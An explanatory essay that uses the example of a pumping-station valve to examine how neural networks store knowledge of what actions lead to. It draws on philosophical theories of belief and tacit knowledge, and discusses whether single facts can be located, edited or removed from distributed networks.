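# How neural networks store knowledge of what actions lead to, and whether it can be edited

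## What is action-outcome knowledge, and what does it mean to store it explicitly?

Action-outcome knowledge is knowledge that doing A in situation S leads to outcome O. A cook who knows that salt draws water out of an aubergine has it, and so, in some sense, does a program that plays chess well. It is hard to say in what sense artificial neural networks, the trained systems behind today's chatbots and many robot controllers, have such knowledge, because nobody writes facts into them. Training adjusts a very large collection of numbers until the system performs well, and those numbers don't include a list of facts that an engineer could read. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued since the 1980s about what such a system stores. The question now matters in practice because developers want to find single pieces of knowledge in a network and change or remove them.

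### One fact about a valve

Suppose that turning the red valve in a pumping station stops the pump. A computer running the station could store this fact as a line in a database. *Representation Learning for Weakly Supervised Relation Extraction* (Li, 2015) describes one such database, Freebase, which stores every fact as a subject, a predicate and an object. The valve's entry would be "turning the red valve / stops / the pump". A program can look up the line when it needs the fact, and an engineer can change the stored fact by editing that line.

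A planning program might use a table of transitions. Each row lists a situation, an action and the situation that follows, such as "pump running", "turn red valve" and "pump stopped". The program plans by chaining rows until it reaches the goal situation.

A trained network may contain nothing that resembles a line or a row. Suppose training rewarded a network whenever the pump stopped on demand, and the network now uses the red valve each time the pump must stop. It has learned a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for each situation. An observer who says that the network knows what the valve does has seen only a disposition, which is a tendency to respond in certain ways in certain conditions, whatever inside the system produces it.

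*Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) explains why having the habit is different from having the fact. Its example is a program that diagnoses faults in appliances. A novice believes that an unplugged appliance won't start, and reasons from this to checking the plug. An expert just follows the rule "if it doesn't start, check the plug". Cummins expects the two to work at different speeds and make different mistakes. For the valve, the novice's version is "if someone turns the red valve, the pump stops" and the expert's is "if the pump must stop, turn the red valve". A machine with only the expert's version has no ready premise for working out that a visitor who turns the valve by leaning on it will stop the pump.

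The expert's rule can be an entry in memory that the machine looks up, or an instruction that the machine only carries out. Cummins compares carrying out a rule in this second way to a rubber band stretching when pulled, since the band doesn't represent any rule about stretching. He does not call a rule that is only carried out knowledge or belief, because the machine cannot use it as a premise or weigh evidence against it.

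### Units, weights and training

A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections. McClelland and Rumelhart (1985), in *Distributed Memory and the Representation of General and Specific Information*, described the units of their model as sending excitatory and inhibitory signals to one another over modifiable connections, and the description still fits the basic design. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit pushes another up or down. A unit multiplies each incoming signal x by the weight w on its connection, adds the results, and passes the sum through a simple function f:

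a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Here b is a constant that training also sets, and a is the unit's activation. Weights stay fixed while the network is in use, but each new input replaces the activations. A camera image of the red valve produces one set, and the next image produces another. Unless someone supplies notes or a transcript, the network must use its weights to store anything it keeps from one input to the next.

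Training begins with more or less random weights. The procedure gives the network an example, measures how far its output is from the desired one, and changes each weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. For a large language model, the task is usually to predict the next word of a text, as Budding (2025) explains in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* If the texts include the station's manuals, the weights shift until "stops the pump" becomes a likely continuation of "turning the red valve". A controller learns from the success and failure of its own actions, and in neither procedure does anyone enter a fact about valves.

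### Local and distributed storage

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, distinguish local codes, in which each unit represents one entity, from distributed codes, in which each entity is a pattern of activity over many units and each unit helps represent many entities. For example, on a control-room wall with a hundred lamps, a local code might use lamp 12 for the red valve and lamp 13 for the blue one. A distributed code might use a pattern of forty lit lamps for the red valve and another pattern that shares many of those lamps for the blue one.

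A neural network stores knowledge in the weights of its connections rather than in its activations. Suppose a network has learned that the red valve stops the pump. In a local scheme, one strong connection can link the unit for the red valve to the unit for "pump stops", and cutting it removes the fact. In a distributed scheme with forty input units, weak connections run from all forty to the many units that jointly represent "pump stops". These connections also store what the network knows about the blue valve, the drain and the siren. Hinton and colleagues point out that a pattern that is not active does not exist anywhere in such a network. The weights allow the network to re-create it, and because each weight helps to store many patterns, they conclude that it is "impossible to point to a particular place" where one memory is stored.

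They add that different kinds of content can still occupy different modules, with storage distributed only within each module, though later discussion often omits this qualification. They describe this arrangement as "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". A network could therefore keep everything about valves in one region and still have no single weight for the red valve.

Distributed codes have an advantage in capacity, which Hinton and colleagues calculate for a simple case. Suppose n units must record where something lies in a space of k dimensions, and each unit switches on when the thing is within a radius r of that unit's centre. As the thing moves along a line, the pattern changes each time it crosses the edge of a unit's zone, so the number of positions the units can tell apart along the line is proportional to n·rᵏ⁻¹. In six dimensions, doubling the radius makes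 the record 32 times as accurate. With one unit for each small, non-overlapping zone, accuracy grows only as the kth root of n. Broad zones stop helping when they approach the size of the whole space, or when the space contains many things at once. *Representation Learning* (2012), a review of the field, adds that a distributed code can reuse each parameter for inputs that have little in common, whereas a method such as a decision tree needs separate parameters for each region of inputs.

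Because of this sharing, what a network learns about one thing also spreads to similar things. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions will also predict that gorillas like them, because the two apes have similar patterns and the changed weights affect both. Hinton counts this automatic generalisation as a benefit in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, but it is a problem for an engineer who wants to change only what a network stores about the red valve.

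Real networks can mix localist and distributed storage. *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?* (2018) shows single units, inside a distributed network, whose activations for one class of input did not overlap with their activations for any other input. *Localist LLMs with Recruitment Learning* (2025) associates dedicated units with easy inspection and manipulation. Whether knowledge without a dedicated unit must be hard to inspect and manipulate depends on what "explicit" means.

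### Four questions in one word

Researchers do not agree on a test for explicitness. *Explicitness with psychological ground* (1998) distinguishes a structural view from a process view and notes that they start from opposite assumptions. Roughly, explicitness depends on the form in which a system holds information in the structural view, and on how readily the system can use that information in the process view. For the valve, it helps to divide explicitness further into four questions about parts, spread, separability and use.

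The database line has sentence-like parts. One part stands for turning the red valve and another for the pump's stopping, and either can appear in other lines. Information can also be present without any such item. Cummins imagines driving directions, made up of turns and house counts, that lead a driver to his door without stating where he lives. Similarly, a robot with the instruction "walk to the third handle on the left and turn it" would stop the pump, though the instruction mentions neither valve nor pump. The fact lies partly in the layout of the station, so if a plumber swapped two handles, the same instruction would do something else.

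An item of knowledge can be stored in one weight, in all of them, or in any number in between, and people tend to infer too much from that number alone.

An item is separable if one can add, change or remove it while the rest stays the same. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* examines an argument by Ramsey, Stich and Garon, who hold that common sense treats beliefs as separable in this way, or "functionally discrete". Items can be separable even when each is spread across all of a network's weights, as an example with two weights shows. Suppose the output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ predicts how far the pump's flow will fall, in litres per second, from its normal rate of 3. The red valve has the input pattern (1, 1) and the blue valve (1, −1). With w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1, the network predicts a fall of 3 for the red valve, which is a full stop, and a fall of 1 for the blue. Both predictions depend on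 both weights. Subtracting 1.5 from each weight lowers the prediction for the red valve to 0 but leaves the prediction for the blue valve at 1, so changing both weights has changed only one item. This result depends on the input patterns. If the blue valve's pattern had been (1, ½), which is much closer to the red valve's, the same subtraction would have lowered its prediction from 2.5 to 0.25.

Conversely, even if an expectation depends on a single weight, changing that weight may delete other expectations too. Suppose a network has one unit that responds to red things and one strong weight from that unit to "machine stops". Changing that weight to delete the network's expectation about the red valve would also delete its expectations about the red lever and the red switch.

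It can also be unclear what counts as one item. If a transition table also records twenty other on-off conditions in the station, the sentence "turning the red valve stops the pump" corresponds to 2²⁰ rows, over a million, one for each combination. An engineer can change any row alone, but to change the fact she must change them all. The same problem arises with networks. Budding contrasts a network that uses one internal process to produce all its answers about the Eiffel Tower with a network that has memorised each question and answer separately. Intervening on the shared process changes all the answers together, but in the second network each answer has to be changed separately. A network that had memorised its answers about the valve would therefore give the right ones without containing any single thing to edit.

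The question about use is whether the item can serve many purposes, such as answering, planning and acting. *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* (Wright, 1986) gives an example from the philosopher Gareth Evans. A rat that has fallen sick from a poisonous food avoids it. A person who believes the food is poisonous may avoid it too, but she may also keep it from her family, take small daily doses to build up resistance, or swallow just enough to get out of an obligation. Her belief can lead to indefinitely many actions, depending on what else she wants and believes, while the rat's state leads only to avoidance. Wright adds that a rat would begin to look like a believer if it kept its young away from the food and moved the food to an aggressor's feeding place. The pump controller, with its single habit, is like the first rat. To be more than that, it would have to guard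 the valve when the pump must keep running, or warn a visitor away from the valve.

Knowledge can also serve many purposes without being stored in sentence-like parts. A simulation of the station's pipes could be used to answer questions about the valve and to guide plans and actions, even though no part of it states the valve's effect, which follows from how the pipes connect. But a sentence-like line can have almost no use if only a program that prints notices for visitors reads it.

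| Where the valve's effect lies | Sentence-like parts | Spread | Separable | Many purposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database line read only by a notice printer | Yes | One entry | Yes | No |
| Single weight from "red" to "machine stops" | No | One weight | No | No |
| Two-weight predictor with patterns (1, 1) and (1, −1) | No | Every weight | Yes | No |
| Simulation of the pipes | No | Many numbers | No, other flows change too | Yes |

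In the sense most useful for neural networks, an explicit representation is a distinct internal item that has parts standing for the action and the outcome, and that the network uses when the knowledge matters. The item can involve any number of weights, so a distributed pattern could qualify if it met these conditions.

### Localising, editing and removing

Localising an item means finding the parts of a network it depends on. For the valve, these would be parts that, when disrupted, stop the network from predicting that the pump will halt, however the question is worded and whatever the camera angle. Restoring them should bring the prediction back. Disrupting them should leave intact what the network stores about the blue valve and about pumps in general. Being able to read the information from some part of the network doesn't show that the prediction depends on that part, just as a gauge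 can reliably show whether the pump is running without affecting it.

An edit is a change to the weights meant to replace one item of knowledge and leave the rest alone. Suppose engineers refit the station so that the red valve opens the drain and the blue valve stops the pump. After two successful edits, the network would give the new answers, use them in planning, and choose the blue valve in an emergency. It would also get the consequences right. For instance, it would stop warning people that turning the red valve will cut off the water. Budding reports that after Meng and colleagues edited a model to locate the Eiffel Tower in Berlin, it placed the Brandenburg Gate on the walk to the tower. Experiments are needed to establish how editing methods work and how often an edit also changes related answers like this.

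Removal aims to delete an item of knowledge without replacing it. A network that has lost the fact about the red valve should be unable to state it, plan with it or act on it, and should have no advantage over a network that was never trained on data about the valve. Refusal is a much weaker result, because a chatbot that refuses to discuss the valve may still store the fact, and a little further training may bring it back into use.

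One reason people want these abilities is to correct errors. Budding describes an image classifier that recognised horses by a watermark that appeared on every horse picture in its training set. A pump controller could make the same kind of mistake. If a siren always sounded when the operators turned the valve, the controller might learn to sound the siren. Another reason is safety. Dangerous knowledge is often action-outcome knowledge, such as which mixture of chemicals produces a poison, and a developer may want to remove the recipe while keeping the rest of the model's knowledge of chemistry.

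People also want to check what a system believes before relying on it, and its behaviour alone may not show this. In Budding's example, a classifier that sorts cats from dogs fits two rules equally well, one about ears and one about pupils, until someone shows it a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils. The corresponding test in the pumping station is to paint the valve blue, but an operator would prefer to know what the system believes before the pump has to stop.

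## What do theories of belief say is stored when someone knows what an action does?

Philosophers have studied this question in people, mostly as a question about belief. Suppose that Rosa, an operator at the pumping station, believes that turning the red valve stops the pump. Representationalists hold that her mind contains an item with that content, and that the item guides what she infers and does. Dispositionalists hold that she believes it because she acts, reacts and reasons as a believer would, whatever her mind contains. Schwitzgebel (2022), in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, argues for dispositionalism but grants that representationalism is probably the dominant model. Knowledge requires more than belief (truth, at least), but the dispute about storage is the same for both. Someone who wanted to change Rosa's mind from the inside would have an item to look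 for if representationalists are right, but if dispositionalists are right, she may have the belief without any such item.

### A stored sentence about the valve

*Belief*, an article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses a robot to explain Jerry Fodor's version of representationalism. The robot's memory contains a machine-language sentence that means "the chemical formula for water is H2O". When someone asks which elements make up water, the robot retrieves the sentence, combines it with others according to rules, and answers. Fodor thought people work in roughly this way, with sentences in an inborn "language of thought". To count as a belief, a stored sentence must also be ready for use in inference and in working out how to achieve goals, so Rosa's sentence about the valve has to come up when she wants the pump to stop. Philosophers say a sentence with this role is in her "belief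 box", a metaphor for the role and not a place in the brain.

Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief*, divides the strong form of the view, which he associates with Fodor and Eric Mandelbaum, into four theses. Presence means that, in the standard case, a person who believes something has a representation with exactly that content, so Rosa has one that means "turning the red valve stops the pump". Discreteness means that the representation is either present or absent, and almost never partly present. Kinematics means that beliefs and desires interact to produce actions, in ways determined by their contents. Rosa turns the valve because she believes that this stops the pump and wants the pump to stop. Specificity means that particular beliefs produce an action and closely related ones do not. Rosa acted on her belief that the valve stops the pump,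 not on her belief that it cuts off the water to the town.

If these theses were true of a system, an engineer would find that its item for the valve was either wholly present or wholly absent. The system would use the same item in planning, and disabling it would prevent the action, while disabling its neighbours would not. Distributed networks challenge the specificity thesis most, since Ramsey, Stich and Garon argue that no single belief in such a network can be identified as the one that caused the action.

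The best-known argument for stored representations starts from the observation that people who can think one thought can usually think related ones. *Belief* describes an imaginary organism whose internal state for P has no part in common with its state for "P and Q". A mind made entirely of such states could believe that turning the red valve stops the pump and that turning the blue valve opens the drain, yet be unable to think that turning the blue valve stops the pump. People who can think the first two thoughts can normally think the third, and Fodor's explanation is that thoughts have parts that people can recombine. These parts also explain how people can think indefinitely many new thoughts and how they draw inferences. Rosa can conclude that turning the red valve floods the cellar from "turning the red valve stops the pump" and "stopping the pump floods the cellar" because the two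 beliefs share a part.

Representationalists also cite a 2012 experiment in which Reverberi and colleagues showed people a sentence such as "If there is a 3 then there is an 8" and then flashed a 3 too briefly for them to notice. The hidden 3 made people respond faster to an 8, but a hidden 8 did not make them respond faster to a 3. Representationalists take this to show that the mind applies a rule to the form of the sentence, though a one-way association from 3 to 8 might produce the same result. The finding is relevant here because a conditional is the natural form for knowledge of what an action leads to.

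Representationalists also argue that the form of a belief affects what people do. In an experiment that Bruner and colleagues published in 1956, people told to make a pile of spades and clubs were much faster and made fewer mistakes than people told to make a pile of cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts, even though both instructions describe the same cards. To explain the difference, a representationalist can point to the extra "not" that the second group had to process. The difference would be hard to explain if believing were only being disposed to sort those cards into that pile.

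*Belief* also describes a version of representationalism on which the representations are more like maps than sentences. Maps, too, have parts that can represent new arrangements, but moving a mountain on a map also changes its distance from the coast and the direction of the path to the oasis. Changing the sentence "the peak is 15 km north of the river" to "20 km" changes no other sentence until someone draws the consequences. Maps cannot easily represent inconsistent beliefs or vague ones, such as the belief that there are some lakes east of the mountain. For an engineer who wants to edit knowledge of the valve, the choice between these formats matters as much as the choice between representationalism and its rival. If the knowledge is stored as sentences, she can change one without updating its consequences. If it is stored as a map of the pipes, many of the consequences update automatically,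 but she cannot change the valve's effect alone.

### A pattern of action and reaction

R. B. Braithwaite defended a form of dispositionalism in the early 1930s, and Gilbert Ryle defended another in 1949. Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, draws on Ryle and explains dispositions with conditionals. Salt is soluble, for example, because it is apt to dissolve if someone puts it in water. He argues that believing something means having enough of the dispositions that people associate with that belief. If Rosa believes that turning the red valve stops the pump, she has behavioral dispositions, such as being ready to turn it in an emergency and to name it when a trainee asks. She also has dispositions to have certain experiences, such as surprise if she turns the valve and the pump keeps running, and cognitive dispositions, such as concluding that a leaking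 red valve needs repair before the pump's next scheduled stop. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient, and how closely a person's dispositions must match those associated with the belief depends on the context.

People act on their dispositions only if nothing interferes. If a gunman forbids Rosa to touch the valve, her standing still does not count against her belief that the valve stops the pump. It does count against it if she wants the pump to stop, is free to act, and says she has no idea how to stop it. Schwitzgebel doubts that anyone can write a general rule that separates excused failures from those that count against a belief.

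The oldest objection to the view is especially troublesome for knowledge of actions. Roderick Chisholm pointed out in 1957 that what a believer does depends on her other beliefs and on what she wants. *Belief* gives the example of rain: a person who believes it is raining takes an umbrella only if she wants to stay dry and thinks that umbrellas help. Similarly, the belief that turning the red valve stops the pump leads to no particular action until someone cares whether the pump runs. An operator who wants the pump to stop may turn the valve, while one who wants it to keep running may lock it. The belief therefore can't be defined by outward behaviour alone. Schwitzgebel avoids this problem because he includes desires and other mental states in his dispositions. But the problem returns for anyone who studies a trained network from outside. A controller that never touches the red valve may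 not know what the valve does, or it may have learned this while being trained to keep the pump running.

Dispositionalists and representationalists disagree most clearly about cases where what a person has stored doesn't match how they behave. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, imagines that a scanner finds the sentence "giraffes are born six feet tall" in Andi's belief box. Andi would guess three feet if asked, and would be surprised to hear the true figure from a zookeeper. On his account, she does not believe the sentence. A careful representationalist can agree, since a sentence that never affects what she says or infers is not playing the role of a belief. The case of Rudolfo, in *Belief*, is harder for representationalists. He steps out of a spacecraft, becomes a tax lawyer and a football fan, and behaves just like someone who knows when tax returns are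 due. Many people would say that he does know this, even though he may have no internal representations of the right sort.

Representationalists reply that dispositions explain too little. Fragility alone does not break a glass; something has to hit it. Similarly, when Rosa turns the valve, something in her must have triggered the action at that moment, and they think the best candidate is a representation becoming active. A dispositionalist can accept that the action had an internal cause without accepting that the cause was an item with the content of the belief. In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, Schwitzgebel (2023) counts his view's minimal commitments about the mind's inner workings as an advantage.

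The two camps also disagree about half-learned beliefs. Suppose Rosa always names the red valve in written tests but reaches for the blue one when the alarm sounds. Schwitzgebel would say that she is in between believing and not believing, and that a full description of her dispositions would leave nothing more to find out. Many representationalists would say that she has two separate stores, one guiding her test answers and the other guiding what she does in an emergency. David Lewis described a division of this kind in his own beliefs. He used to believe that Nassau Street ran roughly east to west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. If Rosa has two stores, correcting the one behind her test answers will not change which valve she reaches for when the alarm sounds. Her behaviour alone does not settle whether she has two stores, so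 an observer could learn something by looking inside her brain.

Schwitzgebel writes in *dispositionalism vs representationalism* (2016) that he would abandon dispositionalism if someone found a structure that a person has if and only if she believes that her daughter is at school. His view rests partly on the prediction that nobody will find one.

### The beers in the fridge

He makes that bet mainly because storing each belief separately would take too many representations. In his 2025 essay, Cynthia believes that there are a few beers in her fridge. She also seems to believe that there are fewer than 100, fewer than 101, and so on without end. Nobody thinks that she has a separate representation for each number. Even without the numbers, her belief has many variants that specify the beer's brand, price, place, container and other features. Nine such features with ten possible values each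 give a billion combinations. If she stored only 1 per cent of them, she would have ten million representations.

Beliefs about actions multiply in the same way. Rosa believes that turning the red valve stops the pump on Tuesdays, that it does so when a plumber turns it, and that it does so when the person turning it wears gloves. Representationalists therefore distinguish core beliefs, which people store, from tacit beliefs, which people can quickly derive from the core ones. (Martin Davies uses "tacit" differently, as discussed below.) Cynthia might store only "there are four bottles of Lucky Lager in the fridge door" and derive the rest, and Rosa might store only the general fact about the valve.

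Schwitzgebel objects that this gives up most of the thesis of presence. If nearly all of Cynthia's beliefs are derived, then people rarely have a representation with exactly the content of their belief. Counting whatever someone can quickly derive as a belief also gives her too many beliefs. Most readers know that a number is divisible by 3 only if the sum of its digits is, so they can quickly work out that 112 is not, since its digits add up to 4. But few of them believed this before they did the sum, though they were disposed to come to believe it. And if someone has two contradictory beliefs, standard logic allows her to derive anything in a few steps, so she would tacitly believe everything.

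He also thinks that no evidence supports the distinction between core and derived beliefs. Cynthia might store "there's beer in the fridge" and derive the belief about the Lucky Lager, or the reverse, or she might store both. Representationalists answer that which beliefs she stores is an ordinary empirical question. Deriving a belief takes longer than retrieving one, so a person who stores "there are eight planets" should confirm it faster than "there are fewer than 127 planets". Schwitzgebel doubts that experimenters could separate this delay from the time people need to process the words, or from other effects of how hard each question is. Representationalists can add that ordinary talk about belief is a poor guide to what the mind contains, so it hardly matters that people don't distinguish core from derived beliefs in everyday conversation.

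The objection about evidence is strong for people but weaker for artificial networks. A psychologist cannot directly change Cynthia's belief about the Lucky Lager and see whether her belief about the beer changes with it. An engineer can try this with a network. If changing the general item about the valve also changes the answers about Tuesdays, plumbers and gloves, those answers depended on the general item. If some of them stay the same, the network must have had another source for them. The results may well not show a sharp line between core and derived beliefs, but they would be evidence. The objection about the number 112 still applies to networks, because a network that gives the right answer after a long chain of reasoning may have worked it out only when asked, as the reader did.

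### One cause behind many answers

The idea of a shared source behind many answers is central to a position between the two camps, which Martin Davies developed in 1990 for systems that follow a rule without containing a statement of it. Budding sets out Davies's account and applies it to language models. A system has explicit knowledge of a rule if it contains a statement of the rule and consults it. A system merely conforms to a rule if its outputs fit the rule, however it produces them. Tacit knowledge, in Davies's sense, falls between the two. The system contains no statement of the rule, but all the responses that fit the rule have a common internal cause.

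He gives three conditions for it. The one he calls semantic description requires that the system's inputs and outputs stand for something. A chatbot's inputs and outputs are sentences, so it meets this condition easily. Causal systematicity is the main condition. Take all the inputs about turning the red valve, such as "The plumber turned the red valve, so the pump…" and "When someone turns the red valve, the pump…", for which the right continuation is "stops". The system is causally systematic, relative to this pattern, if a single mechanism takes it from each of these inputs to its output. The last condition, syntactic structure, concerns how the inputs reach that mechanism. They must share some physical property that engages it, much as all the keys to one lock have the same notches. (Davies's use of "syntactic" has nothing to do with grammar.)

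These conditions address W. V. Quine's worry about unspoken rules, which is that many different rules fit the same behaviour, so it is hard to show which one a system follows. Budding proposes intervening on the network, because changing a shared mechanism alters all the answers about the valve, while memorised answers change only one at a time. Questions from the training set alone might not distinguish the two kinds of network.

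Davies himself denied that networks with distributed codes could have tacit knowledge, because he thought they failed the condition of syntactic structure. In such a network, the pattern for "coffee" differs between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". If the inputs about coffee have no property in common, nothing guarantees that they all engage the same mechanism.

Budding replies that the condition is too strict. Language models turn words into embeddings, lists of numbers that place words with similar meanings close together. She proposes that the inputs about the red valve only need to lie close together. The network can then detect that they are similar and send them through the same mechanism, even if they have no identical part.

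Her proposal makes a common mechanism possible, but closeness does not guarantee one. A system could memorise a thousand sentences about the station, each with its own answer, and respond to a new sentence with the answer of the nearest memorised one. Similar questions about the valve would lie close together and receive the same answer, but the answers would come from separate entries, without the kind of common cause that Davies requires. Actions with opposite outcomes can also lie close together. "Open the valve" and "close the valve", for example, occur in very similar contexts, so a method that places words by their contexts will tend to put them near each other. A network that knows what actions do must therefore often treat close neighbours differently.

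Davies's original condition may also be easier to meet than either side suggests, at least at the start of processing. Standard language models first look up each word, or piece of a word, in a fixed table. The word "valve" therefore starts as the same list of numbers in every sentence that contains it, which gives those sentences an identical property before later layers mix in the context. Budding's weaker condition is still needed for paraphrases that use different words, such as "the red tap".

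In practice, the argument rests on causal systematicity, and the weakened condition adds little. Budding grants that it is difficult to confirm that similar inputs follow identical pathways. Her evidence is indirect. When Meng and colleagues edited one association in a language model, the change mostly carried over to paraphrases. An existing common cause would explain this, but the edit itself could also have created one. For example, an engineer could add a rule to the system with a thousand memorised sentences, so that any input near "red valve" receives the answer "the drain opens". The new answer would carry over perfectly, even though the system had no common cause before the edit. A more direct test would be to disable a mechanism the network already has and check whether all the related answers fail together. Budding calls her evidence preliminary, and adds that the common causes,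 if they exist, may extend over several layers.

Even a network that passes all three tests may lack knowledge of outcomes. Suppose a controller has one mechanism that responds to every camera view of an overheating pump with the command "turn the red valve". It passes the tests because its inputs and outputs stand for things, the views share a recognisable pattern, and a single cause produces all the responses. It therefore has tacit knowledge of the rule "if the pump overheats, turn the red valve", but that rule, like the appliance expert's, covers only what to do. To know what turning the valve does, the controller would also need states that stand for the action and the outcome, and a mechanism that leads from one to the other. For a related reason, philosophers have long doubted whether tacit knowledge is really knowledge. Budding notes that people use a tacit rule of grammar only for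 language but can use a belief almost anywhere.

Needing special tools to find a rule does not make the rule less explicit. Budding distinguishes two ways in which knowledge can be tacit. It may be tacit only for the observer, who needs such tools to find a rule that could in principle be described. Or it may be tacit in a deeper way, because the structure that guides the behaviour cannot be described in meaningful terms, even in principle. Only the deeper kind would permanently prevent an engineer from identifying the knowledge as an item she could name, although she might still change the behaviour it produces.

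### How much work it takes to use the information

David Kirsh, a cognitive scientist, proposed that information is explicit in a system to the degree that the system can extract it with little computation. This measure does not depend on sentences. The numeral "5" gives the number five more explicitly than "the fifth root of 3125", which the reader has to work out. Information in plain language can also be hard to extract. "Police police police police police" is a grammatical English sentence about police whom other police police, but hardly anyone grasps it at once. Explicitness also depends on the system, so for someone who has memorised the powers of 5, "the fifth root of 3125" is as explicit as the numeral. *Explicitness with psychological ground* keeps the idea that explicitness comes in degrees but adds a requirement about structure.

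Kirsh's proposal implies that the same store of knowledge about actions can be explicit for one question and not for another. Suppose the station has 200 controls and a computer that simulates its pipes. To find out what the red valve does, the computer runs the simulation once. To find out which control stops the pump, it may have to run it 200 times. A trained policy can go straight from "the pump must stop" to the red valve, but it offers no direct way to find out what the red valve does. Anyone who says that a system explicitly knows what an action leads to should therefore specify whether the system can go directly from the action to its outcome, from the outcome to the action, or both.

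The measure is harder to apply inside a network. A language model goes through the same number of layers for every word it produces, so any answer it gives within one pass takes about the same time. Instead, researchers can measure how much extra computation they need to read a fact off the network's activations. But this only measures how explicit the fact is to the researchers. The network's later layers may need more computation to use the fact, or may not use it at all.

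### Knowing how to stop the pump

Ryle distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is so. He argued that skill cannot always consist in consulting facts, because consulting the right fact at the right moment is itself a skill. Michael Polanyi added that people know more than they can tell. For example, a cook flipping an egg relies on the feel of the spatula and could not put most of what guides her hand into words.

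The pumping station example involves both kinds of knowledge. A trainee who has read the manual knows that turning the red valve stops the pump, but he may fail to stop it because the valve is stiff and he does not know how to free it. Rosa knows by feel how much force to use, though she has never stated it. A chatbot trained on the manual is in the trainee's position, while a robot controller trained by trial and error may have Rosa's skill without her beliefs. But the two kinds of knowledge overlap, because knowing how to stop the pump on purpose normally requires knowing some way to stop it, and "turning the red valve is a way to stop the pump" is a fact about what an action leads to. A skilled system may therefore store such a fact even if nobody ever wrote it down for it.

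Ryle also distinguished dispositions that are capacities from those that are tendencies. In his 2012 paper, Schwitzgebel takes up Ryle's point that a person can have a capacity without the matching tendency, as with a spouse who can smooth over quarrels but never does. He suggests that knowledge may have more to do with capacities than with tendencies. Rosa knows what the red valve does even if she never touches it in her whole career. A test of what a system usually does measures its tendencies. To test what it knows, one has to find conditions in which it would use the knowledge, for example by giving a controller a new goal that only the red valve can achieve.

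## Does distributed storage make a single item hard to change?

If a controller's knowledge of the red valve is only a disposition, and all of its weights help to produce that disposition, it is tempting to conclude that no engineer could change that one item and leave the rest alone. The inference has three premises:

1. A trained network holds its action-outcome knowledge as a disposition spread over many weights.
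2. A disposition of this kind has no separable part for each item of knowledge.
3. Nobody can find, change or remove an item on its own if it has no separable part.

Ramsey, Stich and Garon made the best-known case for the second premise in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990), although they were writing about human belief, not engineering. They start from how people ordinarily explain one another's behavior. People assume that someone can lose a single belief, as when Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. People also assume that when two beliefs could each lead someone to a conclusion, it may be that only one of them did. In their example, Inspector Clouseau hears the butler say that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for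 the season and that the train no longer runs. Either belief could lead him to infer that the butler is lying, and people assume that there is usually a fact about which one did.

Ramsey and colleagues argue that if human memory is a distributed network of a certain kind, nobody has beliefs like these. Beliefs would then be as unreal as phlogiston, a substance chemists once thought was released by burning. They take no position on whether human memory is such a network.

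### Sixteen facts about animals

To illustrate the argument, Ramsey and colleagues trained a small network, Network A, to judge sixteen statements about dogs, cats and fish. It had 16 input units, 1 output unit and 4 hidden units between them. Its connection weights and the constants for the hidden and output units made up 73 adjustable numbers. The first eight input units encoded the animal and the last eight encoded the feature, so "dogs have fur" was 11000011 followed by 00001111. An output near 1 meant "true" and an output near 0 meant "false". Training stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true statement and below 0.1 for every false one, such as "fish have legs".

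Ramsey and colleagues contrast Network A with a semantic network, an older kind of memory model in which each statement has its own node, linked by labels to the concepts it involves. A researcher can delete the node for one statement without changing anything else. She can also check whether the system used a given node, since a search may end without activating the one for "cats have paws". In Network A, every answer draws on many weights, and each weight carries information about many statements. They conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of one statement helped to cause an answer.

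They then trained Network B in the same way on the same sixteen statements plus "fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many places, and the differences had no systematic relation to the added fact.

Comparing Network A with a separately trained Network B gives only limited evidence about editing. Many settings of 73 numbers can give the right answers to sixteen questions, so two training runs can end far apart even when they use the same statements. The difference between A and B therefore doesn't show the smallest change that would add "fish have eggs" to A, which is what an engineer would want to know.

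Some critics objected that such networks are toys, and that a person can learn where the car keys are from one sentence while a network needs extensive retraining. Ramsey and colleagues reply that their claim is only about what follows if such networks are good models of memory, so it stands even if they are poor ones. Others suggested that the belief that dogs have fur is the pattern that the statement produces in the four hidden units, which in Network A was 21, 75, 73 and 12. But a network has only one such pattern at a time, whereas people can believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials while rarely thinking about it. Critics then proposed that the belief is the lasting disposition to produce the pattern. Ramsey and colleagues answer that these dispositions cannot be separated from one another, so nobody could say that Clouseau's belief about the hotel was active while his belief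 about the train was not.

Ramsey and colleagues concede more to a different objection. A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence over many memory addresses, so that hardly anyone could say where the sentence is, but someone who understood the system could still erase that sentence and no other. A trained network might likewise contain a hidden code that keeps its facts separate. They admit that they cannot rule this out and that finding such a code would seriously undermine their argument, but they think critics have to show that one is likely. That may be a fair burden of proof in a debate about human belief, but it does not support an engineer's claim that editing is impossible, which is true only if no such code exists.

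### Does one item need one part?

Frances Egan's *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* challenges the inference that a belief with no distinct part of a network to itself has no distinct causal role. Molecular geneticists treat the gene that causes sickle-cell anaemia as a single item with its own causal role. The complex of chemical structures that makes up the gene may have no distinct role in biochemistry, but that is no reason to deny that the gene causes the disease. Egan thinks that a belief could likewise be a single item in psychology without being one in the network that produces it.

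She also qualifies the claim about Henry. If he forgets that he unplugged the phone, he also stops believing that he unplugged something and that callers cannot reach him. If people rarely lose exactly one belief, it is unreasonable to expect an edit to a network to change exactly one.

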